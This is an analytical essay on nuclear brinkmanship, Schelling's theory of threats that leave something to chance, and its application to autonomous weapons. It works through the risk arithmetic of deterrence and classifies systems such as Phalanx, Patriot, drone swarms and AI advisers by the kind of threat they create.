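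This helps explain why Schelling could recommend risky threats and also want nuclear forces that were safe against false alarms. In his 1960 article on accidental war, reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A country whose missiles can survive a surprise attack has time to check whether an alarm is real. Its enemy knows this, so it is less afraid of a hasty attack and can also wait.

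He distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers permanently in the air might cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground. But a country with some bombers safely airborne is under less pressure to attack when a warning is ambiguous, so the chance of accidental war might fall.

The two aims are compatible in principle, since a government can want a very low risk in ordinary times and a higher one if its opponent attacks. In practice they conflict, because forces that can wait out a false alarm in peacetime can also do so in a crisis. This removes one of the sources of chance Schelling lists, so the threat depends more on limited war, third parties and confused decision-making.

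### The objection that leaders still choose

In 1985, the political scientist Robert Powell argued that if both sides have secure nuclear forces and their leaders control escalation, starting an all-out war is irrational at every stage. He concluded that such a war was too implausible for a threat to leave anything to chance.

Pauly and McDermott, political scientists at Brown University, started from a similar difficulty in a 2023 article in *International Security*. They argue that an accident may bring down an aircraft or even set off a nuclear weapon, but unless a doomsday machine already exists, nuclear war still requires somebody to decide to respond with nuclear weapons. They therefore replace Schelling's smooth slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge down, perhaps injured but still able to decide whether to climb back up.

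In March 2023, Russian pilots brought down an American drone over the Black Sea. Schelling had called one aircraft flying dangerously close to another the purest real-life example he knew of a threat that leaves something to chance. In this case the dangerous flying ended in a loss but not in a war between the United States and Russia, so the ledge describes the episode better than the slope.

Pauly and McDermott do not conclude that brinkmanship is impossible. They argue that a leader's choice can itself be a source of chance, and describe three ways in which this happens:

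- After an accident, the leader still decides how to respond, but nobody can be sure what the decision will be.
- A leader may lose self-control and escalate out of panic or rage, or may act on a false alarm or a misreading of the enemy.
- Somebody else may make the decision, such as an officer with delegated authority or the enemy's own leader in a limited war.

The argument is based on research into how people decide under stress. Leaders in a crisis have to think quickly, so they rely more on emotion. Anger makes people take more risks and expect to win, while fear makes them more cautious. The desire for revenge can make retaliation attractive even when it achieves nothing else. During the 1973 Middle East war, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger warned the Soviet ambassador that Washington would not accept Soviet troops in the conflict. The ambassador replied that people in Moscow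 "have become so angry, they want troops". An opponent that believes such a remark can no longer assume that the other side will weigh the consequences and stop.

This criticism of Schelling is partly a matter of emphasis, since panic, madness and faulty decision-making were already on his list, and he had written in the same year that wars result from decisions. But it does mean that someone checking a claim about risk needs to ask both whether an accident could happen and whether it could believably lead to a decision for war, which depends on who would decide and in what state of mind.

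In the 2023 roundtable, Jacques Hymans supported this argument with the historian Marc Trachtenberg's account of July 1914. Trachtenberg argued that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had given up trying to control events rather than lost control of them. Other scholars dispute this account, and it conflicts with Slantchev's description of governments trapped by their mobilisation plans. The disagreement matters because, according to Trachtenberg, the theory of inadvertent war rests to an extraordinary degree on this single case.

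Marika Landau-Wells stressed that only the target's beliefs can produce leverage. Furious leaders and careless officers give the threatener no leverage if the target cannot imagine them starting a war. She thought that attention to human choice made some paths to war less believable and others more so. A target has less reason to fear accidents if it expects leaders to stop and think after one, but more reason to fear provoking a leader if it can imagine him lashing out in anger.

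Joshua Rovner drew a more sceptical conclusion from the same psychology. Leaders tend to think their adversaries are more united and competent than they are, so they are slow to believe that an adversary might have an accident or lose control of its officers, and more likely to assume that whatever happened was deliberate. Rovner also suggested that a government that hints at accidents instead of making a clear threat may seem to lack resolve. He thought such hints might neither win concessions nor cause escalation. Pauly and McDermott agreed in principle that psychology could limit coercion, but thought the net effect was still unclear.

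They also admitted to a puzzle about assurance. An opponent who is convinced that events are out of the leader's control may see no reason to expect safety after complying. The roulette box avoids this problem because it stops when the enemy meets the demands. A furious leader or an officer with delegated authority may not stop so reliably. When somebody claims that a risk will force an opponent to back down, it therefore helps to ask how backing down would end the risk.

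### A stray aircraft in the Cuban crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the confused pilot of an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Pauly and McDermott recount that the American fighters sent to meet the plane carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles because standard alert procedures called for them.

The incident fits Schelling's theory fairly well. The danger was real, and neither President Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had planned it. The fighters were carrying nuclear weapons because American forces were on alert, so settling the crisis would have reduced the danger. The incident also fits the objection, since an exchange of fire between a few aircraft would not by itself have been a nuclear war, and someone would still have had to decide what to do next.

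Whether the incident gave Kennedy any leverage is less clear. Pauly and McDermott think it helped make the situation seem to be slipping out of control, along with several false missile warnings and the shooting down of another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. In their account, Khrushchev was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk. But the naval blockade was also putting pressure on him, so the effect of one stray aircraft cannot be isolated.

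Khrushchev could also respond only to dangers he knew about. Hidden dangers make war more likely without putting extra pressure on the opponent. He could learn that an American plane had entered Soviet airspace, but he had no obvious way to know what the fighters were carrying. According to Weiner, Kennedy and his advisers were also taking a larger risk than they realised, because they did not understand that the nuclear weapons in Cuba were already functional.

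Weiner argues that people give leaders credit for outcomes that owed a good deal to luck. The peaceful end of the Cuban crisis is weak evidence that the leaders controlled the risk. If the chance of war had been 10%, the crisis would still have had a 90% chance of ending peacefully.

### The record of nuclear coercion

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 compellent military threats made between 1918 and 2001. They found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states, even after allowing for the possibility that states choose when to make threats. They argue that this is because nuclear weapons are not much use for seizing territory, and using them to punish an opponent has severe consequences for the state that uses them. They accept that the weapons may still be useful for deterrence.

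Their later book reached a similar conclusion. Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2019), introducing a discussion of the book in *Roundtable XI-15*, highlighted its finding that nuclear-armed states had been less successful at coercion than states without nuclear weapons.

These results count against the idea that merely having a nuclear arsenal creates enough risk to make opponents give way. Kissinger held a version of this view, according to *Standoffs*, a chapter of the same book. He thought overt threats had become unnecessary because every calculation of risk would have to include the Soviet nuclear stockpile. If this background risk were enough to compel opponents, nuclear-armed states should have succeeded more often.

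Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, used a different dataset and reached a more favourable conclusion about nuclear weapons. He found that states with nuclear superiority over their opponents were more likely to prevail in crises. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, he reported that the relationship also held among nuclear-armed states alone. Rovner notes that critics have found Kroenig's historical case studies less convincing.

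Another post on Duck of Minerva explains why success rates may be a poor measure of leverage. Suppose strong states demand 90% of what is in dispute and get it half the time, while weak states demand 30% and also get it half the time. Their success rates are identical, but the strong states gain three times as much. Nuclear-armed states might similarly use their leverage to demand more, in which case it would not raise their success rate.

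States also choose which crises to enter. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), Downes and Glaser argue that researchers on both sides of the debate have not properly accounted for this. If both states had a chance to avoid a crisis and neither took it, they are probably well matched in commitment and capability. Nobody can then predict the winner, and the signals they send during the crisis decide the outcome. In an earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), Downes and Glaser found that nuclear compellence succeeded about 30% of the time. That is enough to show that it can work, but not that manufactured risk was the reason.

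None of these studies tests Schelling's idea directly. They compare states by the weapons they had, but a nuclear-armed state can make a threat while keeping its forces under tight control. Sechser and Fuhrmann think that leaders rarely give up control deliberately, and have written of a "brinkmanship myth". Pauly and McDermott reply that researchers should look for chance outside such deliberate choices, because it can affect a crisis even when leaders are trying to stay in control. By their count there have been only about twenty nuclear crises, so the historical record may never show how often a leader gained anything by giving up control.

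## Calculating when certainty beats risk

A machine that always retaliates and a risk that nobody fully controls can both be reduced to two numbers, the chance of disaster if the challenger attacks and the chance if it doesn't. Schelling worked out much of the arithmetic in chapter 7 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, just before he introduced threats that leave something to chance.

He began by distinguishing promises from threats. A promise is a burden when it succeeds, because the promiser then has to keep it, whereas a threat is a burden when it fails. The guarantor therefore has reason to threaten less than certain disaster only if something might go wrong.

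### The smallest threat that works

Schelling's model gives each side three possible outcomes:

| | Guarantor | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger complies | 1 | 0 |
| Challenger attacks, no disaster | 0 | 1 |
| Challenger attacks, disaster follows | −Y | −X |

The scale differs from the one in Slantchev's figures, but this doesn't matter because a player's choice depends only on the differences between its own outcomes. Two of the three values can therefore always be set to 0 and 1.

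Call the response probability r. A challenger that attacks gets 1 with probability 1 − r and −X with probability r, which averages 1 − r(1 + X). Complying gives it 0. The threat therefore deters when

r > 1/(1 + X)

With X = 5, this gives the one in six used earlier. The rest of the calculations use X = 9 and Y = 20, so the response probability must exceed 10%. Both values are far too low for a nuclear war. If the challenger would lose 999 times what it hoped to gain, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a response would be enough.

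### What a failed threat costs

A threat can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with its size, such as a misjudged opponent or a message that never arrives. Let P be the chance of such a failure. The guarantor gets 1 if the threat succeeds and loses rY on average if it fails, so the threat is worth

1 − P − P × r × Y

Suppose P is 10%. Certain retaliation is then worth 1 − 0.1 − 2 = −1.1, so the guarantor would do better to make no threat and lose the province, which is worth 0. A response probability just above 10% deters the same challengers and is worth about 0.7. The table shows how the value changes with the chance of failure:

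| Response probability | P = 2% | P = 10% | P = 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 10% | 0.94 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| 25% | 0.88 | 0.40 | −1.10 |
| 45% | 0.80 | 0.00 | −2.50 |
| 100% | 0.58 | −1.10 | −6.35 |

Certain retaliation is worth threatening only if P is below 1/(1 + Y), or 4.8%. Once P reaches a third, no threat is worth making, because any risk large enough to deter is too dangerous when deterrence fails.

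In every column, the smallest effective threat is the best one. That result depends on the assumption, which Schelling himself called somewhat special, that a bigger threat fails just as often as a smaller one. This would be true if there were only two kinds of burglars, those who steal for money and are easily deterred and those who steal for fun and can't be deterred at all. If burglars vary more gradually, a higher chance of prison deters more of them.

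The same could be true of challengers. If a 10% risk of retaliation deters nine challengers in ten, and a risk just above 50% would deter all the rest, raising the risk to that level increases the value of the threat from 0.7 to 1. But if 1% of all challengers would attack whatever the risk, the threat is worth 0.70 at a 10% risk, 0.89 at 50% and 0.79 when retaliation is certain. If 3% would attack regardless, the 10% risk is best again.

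Certain retaliation never beats the smallest threat that would deter the same challengers, because it only adds a worse outcome when deterrence fails. But the guarantor can use it without knowing how small that threat could be. This helps when the guarantor is unsure how much risk the challenger will tolerate but fairly confident that the challenger can be deterred at all.

### Threats that go off by accident

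Disaster can also happen when the challenger complies. A watchdog fierce enough to bite every trespasser may also bite some people who stay off the property. Schelling's other example is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. He can make this threat only by starting to carry it out, so he has to survive long enough for the hitchhiker to understand and obey. If the car were perfectly safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to crash at 60, he would have no usable threat.

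Schelling assumed that the chance of an accident is a fixed fraction, a, of the response probability. If the challenger always means to comply, the threat is worth (1 − ar) − arY to the guarantor. This is positive only if

r < 1/(a(1 + Y))

If a is 0.2, certain retaliation would bring a 20% chance of accidental disaster and be worth −3.2. The response probability has to be above 10% to deter and below about 24% to be worthwhile. If a is above about 0.48, no response probability is high enough to deter and low enough to be worthwhile.

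### The gap between response and accident

Schelling left the challenger's side of the calculation unchanged, so his 10% minimum stays the same. But a challenger that knows about the accidents has less reason to comply. The following extension, which is not in his book, allows for this by treating the accident probability, q, as a separate number.

A challenger that complies now gets −qX on average instead of 0. Attacking is still worth 1 − r(1 + X), where r includes every way in which disaster could follow an attack. The threat deters when −qX is larger, which can be rearranged as

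r − q > (1 − q)/(1 + X)

The challenger therefore responds to the gap between r and q. If both are 90%, disaster is very likely but the threat deters nobody. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, argued more generally that the deterrent value of a punishment is proportional to the chance of suffering it after a provocation minus the chance of suffering it without one. Myerson added that powerful countries may have more trouble convincing others of their restraint than of their resolve.

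The guarantor has its own upper limit on q. Even if the challenger always tries to comply, the guarantor gets 1 with probability 1 − q and −Y with probability q. Its expected payoff is above 0 only if q is below 1/(1 + Y), which is 4.8% in the example.

| Accident probability | Response probability needed to deter | Value to the guarantor if the challenger always complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 |
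| 1% | 10.9% | 0.79 |
| 2% | 11.8% | 0.58 |
| 4.8% | 14.3% | 0.00 |
| 10% | 19% | −1.10 |

A few percentage points of accident risk hardly change the threat the guarantor has to make, but they quickly cancel out its gains. A worse disaster widens this difference, because a larger X means a smaller probability of response is enough to deter, while a larger Y lowers the maximum accident probability the guarantor can accept. If Y were 2,000, that maximum would be about 0.05%.

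### Comparing a machine with a risky crisis

Putting failure and accident together gives the value of any threat that is large enough to deter:

(1 − P) × [1 − q(1 + Y)] − P × r × Y

Suppose the guarantor can protect the province for a month in one of two ways. It can switch on a machine that has a 95% chance of responding to an attack and a 0.1% chance of going off by accident. Or it can put its bombers on alert and send troops to the border, which creates a 12% chance of disaster if the challenger attacks and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Both options deter the challenger, but deterrence can fail. If the chance that it fails is 1%, the machine is worth 0.78 and the deployment 0.55. If the chance is 10%, the machine is worth −1.02 and the deployment 0.28. The machine is better as long as the chance that deterrence fails is below about 2.3%.

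Automatic retaliation is safer than deliberately created risk while the challenger complies, which is most of the time, but more dangerous when deterrence fails. It is the better choice when the accidents it avoids matter more than the extra disasters it causes.

A machine that retaliates automatically does better than deliberately created risk if its trigger is clear, its sensors rarely give false alarms and the guarantor understands its opponent well. An invasion by a single hostile army across a marked border comes closer to meeting these conditions than a cyberattack, a shipment of arms to rebels or a series of small border incidents. A machine does badly if the opponent might not understand the trigger, or if a rebellious commander or a third country could set it off.

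The machine also does badly if it stays on for years. An accident probability of 0.1% a month adds up to 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%, over ten years. If keeping the province for the whole period is worth 1, the accumulated risk passes the 4.8% limit after about four years. To stay within the limit for a decade, the machine would need an accident probability of no more than about 0.04% a month.

A roulette box that stops when the challenger complies may run for only a few weeks, so its owner can accept a much higher risk per week. A machine that stays off until a crisis has the same advantage, but someone has to decide to switch it on before the attack, and a quick challenger may attack first.

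### Partial belief in the machine

Schelling treated belief in a trip wire as a matter of degree, and partial belief in a machine can deter too, as the earlier example showed. A fuller calculation also counts the chance that a leader would retaliate anyway. Let b be the challenger's belief that the response really is automatic, m the chance that such a machine would work, and h the chance that a human leader would retaliate if there were no machine. The response probability as the challenger sees it is

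r = b × m + (1 − b) × h

With b = 20%, m = 90% and h = 2%, this is 18% + 1.6% = 19.6%, nearly twice what is needed if accidents are negligible. About 9% belief in the machine would be enough.

This helps the guarantor to deter, but it puts an honest guarantor at a disadvantage. The challenger sees a risk of about 20%, while a guarantor that has actually built the machine faces a 90% chance of disaster if deterrence fails. With P = 10%, the real machine is worth −0.9, ignoring accidents. A false announcement that the challenger finds equally believable is worth 0.86, because a leader who is free to choose will probably not retaliate.

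### Deterrence under false alarms

Sensors trigger an automatic response, and they can miss an attack or raise a false alarm. Suppose they detect 90% of attacks and give a false alarm 2% of the time when there is no attack. If the machine responds to every alarm, the probability that it responds to an attack (r) is 90% and the probability that it responds by accident (q) is 2%. If it responds to half of the alarms, r falls to 45% and q to 1%. Making the response to an alarm more certain therefore raises both r and q, whereas better sensors can raise r while lowering q.

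With these sensors, the guarantor doesn't need to respond to every alarm. A machine that responded to a random 12% of them would have a response probability of 10.8%, which is still enough to deter, and an accident probability of 0.24%. If the challenger always complies, that machine is worth 0.95 to the guarantor, compared with 0.58 for a machine that always responds.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) studied this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, with cyberattacks in mind. Their model has one defender and several possible attackers. The defender sees an imperfect signal, so it can detect an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker. Each attacker compares what it would gain by attacking with how much the attack would raise its chance of suffering retaliation. That increase is the same gap as before, but here the attacker keeps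 what it gained even if the defender retaliates.

Reducing false alarms always improves deterrence in this model. An attack then raises the chance of an alarm by more, and the defender is more willing to act on an alarm that is more likely to be real. Blaming the wrong party also weakens deterrence, because a country that expects to be punished for attacks it didn't make has less to lose by attacking. In 1998 the US Department of Defense found intruders in military computer networks as the United States prepared for possible military action in Iraq. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. An automatic system acting on the first attribution would have punished Iraq for something it hadn't done.

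Better evidence can weaken deterrence. In one example from Baliga and colleagues, the defender learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses. It can now be sure about some attacks, but it becomes less willing to retaliate when the code is missing. The chance that North Korea attacks rises from a quarter to a third. This happens because the defender decides how to respond after seeing the evidence, and it could avoid the problem by fixing its response in advance.

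The results on commitment are the closest this work comes to a case for automatic retaliation. If a defender can bind itself to a policy in advance, every attacker attacks less often. It can do this to some extent through military doctrine, if commanders are penalised for ignoring it, or by authorising officers to respond without asking civilian leaders. But under the best policy, the defender may retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous than it would without the commitment, because once attackers hold back, a larger share of the alarms are false.

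When deterrence makes attacks rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. Suppose the sensors catch 90% of attacks and give a false alarm in 1% of the months without an attack. If the challenger attacks in one month out of ten, about 91% of alarms are real. If deterrence reduces attacks to one month in a thousand, only about 8% are. Retaliating automatically after every alarm would then usually punish a challenger that had not attacked.

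The model can't be applied directly to nuclear war because it assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who was responsible, whereas nuclear retaliation is ruinous even against the right target. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) added signals from the defender about its ability to retaliate, which the attacker can't check. They found that these signals can sometimes deter attacks.

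### When both sides choose how much risk to run

In Schelling's chapter 7, the guarantor sets the odds and the challenger decides whether to accept them. In a real crisis, both sides can raise the risk or stop. Robert Powell, who had objected in 1985 that leaders would always choose to stop short of nuclear war, also developed models that assume a danger of losing control. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) compares brinkmanship to an auction in which states bid by raising the risk they share. The crisis continues until one state finds the risk too high and gives way, or until events get out of control.

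Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run to prevail. Resolve is higher if the state values winning more or would lose more by giving way, and lower if the disaster would be worse. In the running example, the challenger's resolve is 1/(1 + X), or 10%, and the guarantor's is 1/(1 + Y), or 4.8%, the same two limits as before.

If both sides knew these figures, there would be no crisis. The guarantor would expect the other side to accept more risk, so it would give up the province at the start rather than run some risk and then give way. Schelling's 10% threat works with the same numbers only because he assumed the guarantor had already committed itself. A guarantor that can still call off the risk would do so before it became high enough to deter. On these numbers, then, manufactured risk needs some of the same advance commitment as a doomsday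 machine.

In Powell's account, crises happen when the balance of resolve is uncertain and each side thinks it is probably the more determined. Neither side has to be reckless, since both may hate raising the risk and still prefer it to backing down. Powell complained that other scholars had cited leaders' caution as evidence against the theory, even though the theory predicts it.

In this model, a side with less to lose from disaster pushes harder in a crisis. If a missile defence halves the guarantor's expected loss, from 20 to 10, the guarantor's resolve rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. Powell concluded that an American missile defence would make a hostile state somewhat more likely to back down, but would also raise the risk of a nuclear strike on the United States unless it was extremely effective. This could happen even if nobody overestimated the defence.

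In Powell's later model, from *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), a state chooses how much military force to use. More force improves its chances in the fighting but also raises the risk of nuclear war. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve. If the risk rises more steeply with force, fighting at high levels of violence becomes less likely and fighting at lower levels more likely, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox. *Threading the Needle* (2025) uses the same trade-off to argue that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent more effectively if it has a conventional operation that can succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds the state wants to respect.

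In Schram (2025), *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, the nuclear risk depends on how long the fighting lasts. At every moment, a conventional war has some chance of ending in victory for one side and some chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, so they run more risk. For example, if an evenly matched war would last about a month on average and the rate of nuclear accidents is 3% a month, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is about 2.9%. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the war lasts about 11 days on average and the chance falls to 1.1%. This gives states a reason to fight decisively rather than with restraint, and Schram thinks it helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully.

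In Schram's model, a higher nuclear risk doesn't always strengthen deterrence, because the guarantor still has to choose whether to fight. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a conventional war, and fighting lowers the guarantor's payoff by 0.2 and the challenger's by 0.6. With a 1% chance that the war turns nuclear, fighting is worth about 0.1 to the guarantor and −0.2 to the challenger. The guarantor would fight, so the challenger doesn't attack. If the chance rises to 3%, fighting is worth about −0.3 to the guarantor. It would now give up the province, and the challenger, knowing this, attacks.

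Schram lists greater automation of launch decisions as one of the things that raise this risk. A government that automates its nuclear launch but lets its leaders decide whether to fight for the province could therefore make its promise to defend the province less believable.

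## Classifying an autonomous weapon by the kind of threat it creates

The calculations above start from a response probability and an accident probability, but nobody can read either number off a weapon. Two systems that both count as autonomous may create quite different threats, or no threat at all. Five questions help to sort them:

1. Does the trigger produce a fixed response? If the same event always sets off the same action, an opponent can foresee what an attack would bring. If the software picks among several actions, the opponent has to guess.
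2. Can leaders stop it in time? A veto counts only if somebody with authority over war and peace could use it before the response is over.
3. Does the danger exist before any defiance? If it does, it adds to the accident probability.
4. Does the danger fall when the opponent complies? If it doesn't, the opponent gains no safety by backing down.
5. Does the opponent know? A danger it has never heard of can't change its decision.

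Automatic retaliation is a fixed response that stays dormant until the opponent defies the threat. Leaders can't stop it, and the opponent knows about it. Manufactured risk is a known danger that leaders only partly control, and it grows if the opponent defies them and shrinks if the opponent complies. If leaders can stop the response, it is an ordinary threat, and its credibility depends on what they would choose. A danger that stays the same whatever the opponent does gives nobody leverage.

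The questions are worth asking twice, first about the weapon's own action and then about the war that might follow. A ship's gun may be certain to fire at an incoming missile while the ship's government can still choose to do nothing more.

### Phalanx and Patriot

Phalanx is a gun that US Navy ships carry as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. It counts as an autonomous weapon when a crew sets it to find and engage missiles by itself. It has this mode because waiting for someone to approve the shot could mean losing the ship (Leys 2018, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*).

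Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, would call it automatic instead, because defensive guns of this kind repeat pre-programmed actions within narrow limits and fire at objects, not people. They reserve the word autonomous for weapons that operate for long periods in open and changing surroundings, may attack people, and may learn. They admit that the line between the two is blurred, because some supposedly automatic systems already fire back at the source of incoming fire.

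Phalanx's own response is about as close to fully automatic as that of any weapon in service. An incoming missile triggers a burst of fire before anyone has time to intervene, and the gun does not fire if no missile comes. Other navies know that it works this way. It could fire at a harmless object by mistake, so it creates a slight danger even before any defiance. But it responds by destroying a missile, which punishes nobody. If it deters at all, it does so by making an attack less likely to succeed, which strategists call deterrence by denial. The two governments still decide whether the attack leads to war.

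A system that fires back at the launcher may be no more autonomous than Phalanx, but it can kill the launcher's crew, which would give the other government a reason to retaliate. A weapon's strategic effect therefore depends less on its degree of autonomy than on what the other side would lose and who would then have to decide how to respond.

A weapon can kill friendly forces when it is triggered by mistake, as happened with Patriot, a land-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery misclassified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile and shot it down as it returned to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot batteries had several friendly-fire incidents in that war, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, treats them as a case of automation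 bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much. Crews had false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. Leys cites a Pentagon advisory board's finding that training had taught crews to trust the software when a threat left them too little time to react.

A crew member who has to approve a shot within seconds, and who is trained to believe the screen, will usually approve it, so the response is nearly fixed even though a human is formally in the loop. No general or president could have stopped the shot at the Tornado either.

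The danger of such mistakes was a hazard, and it was worthless as a threat to Iraq. It fell on Britain, an ally that had defied nobody, and Iraq couldn't have ended it by backing down in a particular dispute. If the jet had belonged to a hostile nuclear power, the same mistake might have started a crisis, but two governments would still have had to decide how to respond. The outcome depended far more on the relationship between the governments than on the missile, and the United States and Britain remained allies.

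### Drones, swarms and weapons that can't be recalled

A drone with a remote pilot creates an ordinary threat, because a person chooses each strike and a leader can recall the drone. A drone that chooses its own targets still creates an ordinary threat if a leader has to order each launch.

Swarms are harder to classify because of how they may interact. In October 2016 the US Department of Defense demonstrated 103 small drones, called Perdix, that made decisions collectively and flew in formation. Altmann and Sauer imagine two hostile swarms close together in a severe crisis. A swarm that waits may lose its drones, so its software has to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, by evading or perhaps by counter-attacking. If the software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or if one drone malfunctions, the swarm may fire. The other swarm then responds to a real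 attack, and the fighting may spread before anyone on either side understands how it began.

Testing would not rule this out, because neither military can try its software against the other's. Altmann and Sauer point to similar runaway interactions in commerce. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two sellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought the book, and one seller intervened. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped to drive American share prices down sharply until a safety mechanism suspended trading. No higher authority could suspend a battle between two states in this way.

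The analogy supports the claim that such interactions can surprise the systems' owners. It provides little evidence of how often this would happen in a military setting, where each side can programme its drones to retreat when in doubt. Altmann and Sauer also limit their claim to cases where both sides have such weapons, because otherwise there is no second swarm to react and this path to escalation disappears.

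A swarm beside a disputed border could nevertheless be manufactured risk. Leaders can't prevent the first exchange of fire, though they can try to stop what follows. The danger begins once the two swarms are close together, even if nobody has crossed the border. The guarantor therefore gains leverage only if it sends the swarm during a dispute and withdraws it when the challenger gives way. A swarm that patrols permanently mostly just adds danger.

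The opponent may also not know whether it is facing an autonomous weapon, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical from outside. Altmann and Sauer note that the difference may be a single checkbox in a program, and that even a state that allowed inspections could change the setting back within minutes. They suggest keeping sealed digital records of the data and commands that pass between a weapon and its operators, so that inspectors could check afterwards who or what had chosen the target. Such records might help enforce a treaty, but they would be available too late to deter an attack.

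Leys describes a scenario in which an adversary's compliance doesn't reduce the danger. The United States and China are fighting in the South China Sea, and stealthy American robotic submarines have orders to sink any Chinese warship they meet. Each side then destroys much of the other's communications. Two weeks later the United Nations arranges a ceasefire, but the news hasn't reached one submarine, which sinks a Chinese cruiser even though China has complied. American officials have to admit that they can't call the submarines off, and China leaves the negotiations. Leys compares these weapons with the Japanese soldiers who held out on Pacific islands after 1945. Japan's promise of peace remained believable because the holdouts were almost harmless, but an American promise might not be believable while robotic submarines could still attack.

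In another of Leys's scenarios, Congress wants robots to replace the American soldiers on the border between North and South Korea. South Korea worries that the United States would then have less reason to fight for it. One remedy would be to programme robots already in place to strike North Korean targets once a certain number of North Korean troops cross the border. The robots would have to cut contact with American commanders once the strike was triggered, because South Korea might otherwise expect Washington to call them off. Leys calls this a "doomsday device approach" and warns that a software fault or a large military exercise could set it off. It is the clearest case of automatic retaliation among these examples, more automatic even than Perimeter, which left the decision to an officer.

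### AI that advises commanders

Some military AI does not fire weapons. The South China Morning Post reported in May 2026 that American forces had used AI more extensively in the war with Iran than in any earlier war. One of the systems, Palantir's Maven, combined data from many sources and recommended possible operations.

A system like this has no trigger, and commanders can reject its advice, so the threat still seems to be an ordinary one. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that this authority can mean little in practice when time is short and nobody can see how the software reached its conclusion. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which some of the people monitoring a set of instruments had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse.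 They missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

The result suggests that an AI adviser can raise the chance of a mistaken decision to escalate, although the participants were not generals choosing whether to start a war, and a commander may have other advisers who disagree with the AI's advice. An opponent can hardly observe that chance and may not be able to reduce it by backing down, so it provides little leverage over the opponent.

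The table gives the answers for each weapon's own action, with the resulting classification in the last column.

| System | Fixed response? | Can leaders stop it in time? | Danger before defiance? | Does it fall with compliance? | Does the opponent know? | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | No | Slight | Yes | Yes | Automatic defence, with war still a choice |
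| Patriot in 2003 | Nearly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Hazard |
| Remotely piloted drone | No | Yes | Slight | Yes | Yes | Ordinary threat |
| Two opposing swarms | No | Not the first exchange | Yes | Only if the owner withdraws its swarm | It sees the drones but not the software | Manufactured risk in a crisis, hazard on permanent patrol |
| Robotic submarines out of contact | Yes | No | No, if launched only in war | No | Perhaps not | Hazard after a ceasefire |
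| Border robots that cut contact | Yes | No | Some | Yes | Only if it believes the claim | Automatic retaliation |
| AI adviser | No | Yes, if they doubt the advice | Some | Unclear | Barely | Ordinary threat with a greater chance of error |

### Near-certain clashes and uncertain wars

In most of these cases, autonomy in a weapon makes a local engagement nearly certain, but people still decide whether to start a general war, so autonomy adds a risk of general war rather than a near certainty of it.

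Let k be the chance that an attack leads to an armed clash, and w the chance that leaders turn a clash into general war. The response probability in the earlier arithmetic is then r = k × w. Autonomous weapons that respond automatically can raise k towards 100%, but r cannot exceed w. If leaders would almost never go to war over a clash, making the clash certain barely raises the chance of general war.

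The accident probability works the same way, with the chance of a mistaken clash in place of k. The figures below are invented and assume that leaders react to a mistaken clash as they would to a deliberate one. As before, the challenger would lose nine times what it hopes to gain, so the gap between r and q has to be just under 10% to deter it.

| Forces at the border | Clash if the challenger attacks | Clash if it complies | War after a clash | r | q | Gap |
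|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed patrols | 70% | 5% | 20% | 14% | 1% | 13% |
| Autonomous patrols, same reaction to losses | 95% | 10% | 20% | 19% | 2% | 17% |
| Autonomous patrols, milder reaction to losses | 95% | 10% | 10% | 9.5% | 1% | 8.5% |

In the second row, autonomy strengthens deterrence but also causes more accidents. In the third row, it makes a clash almost certain, but the threat no longer deters because neither government cares enough about losing robots.

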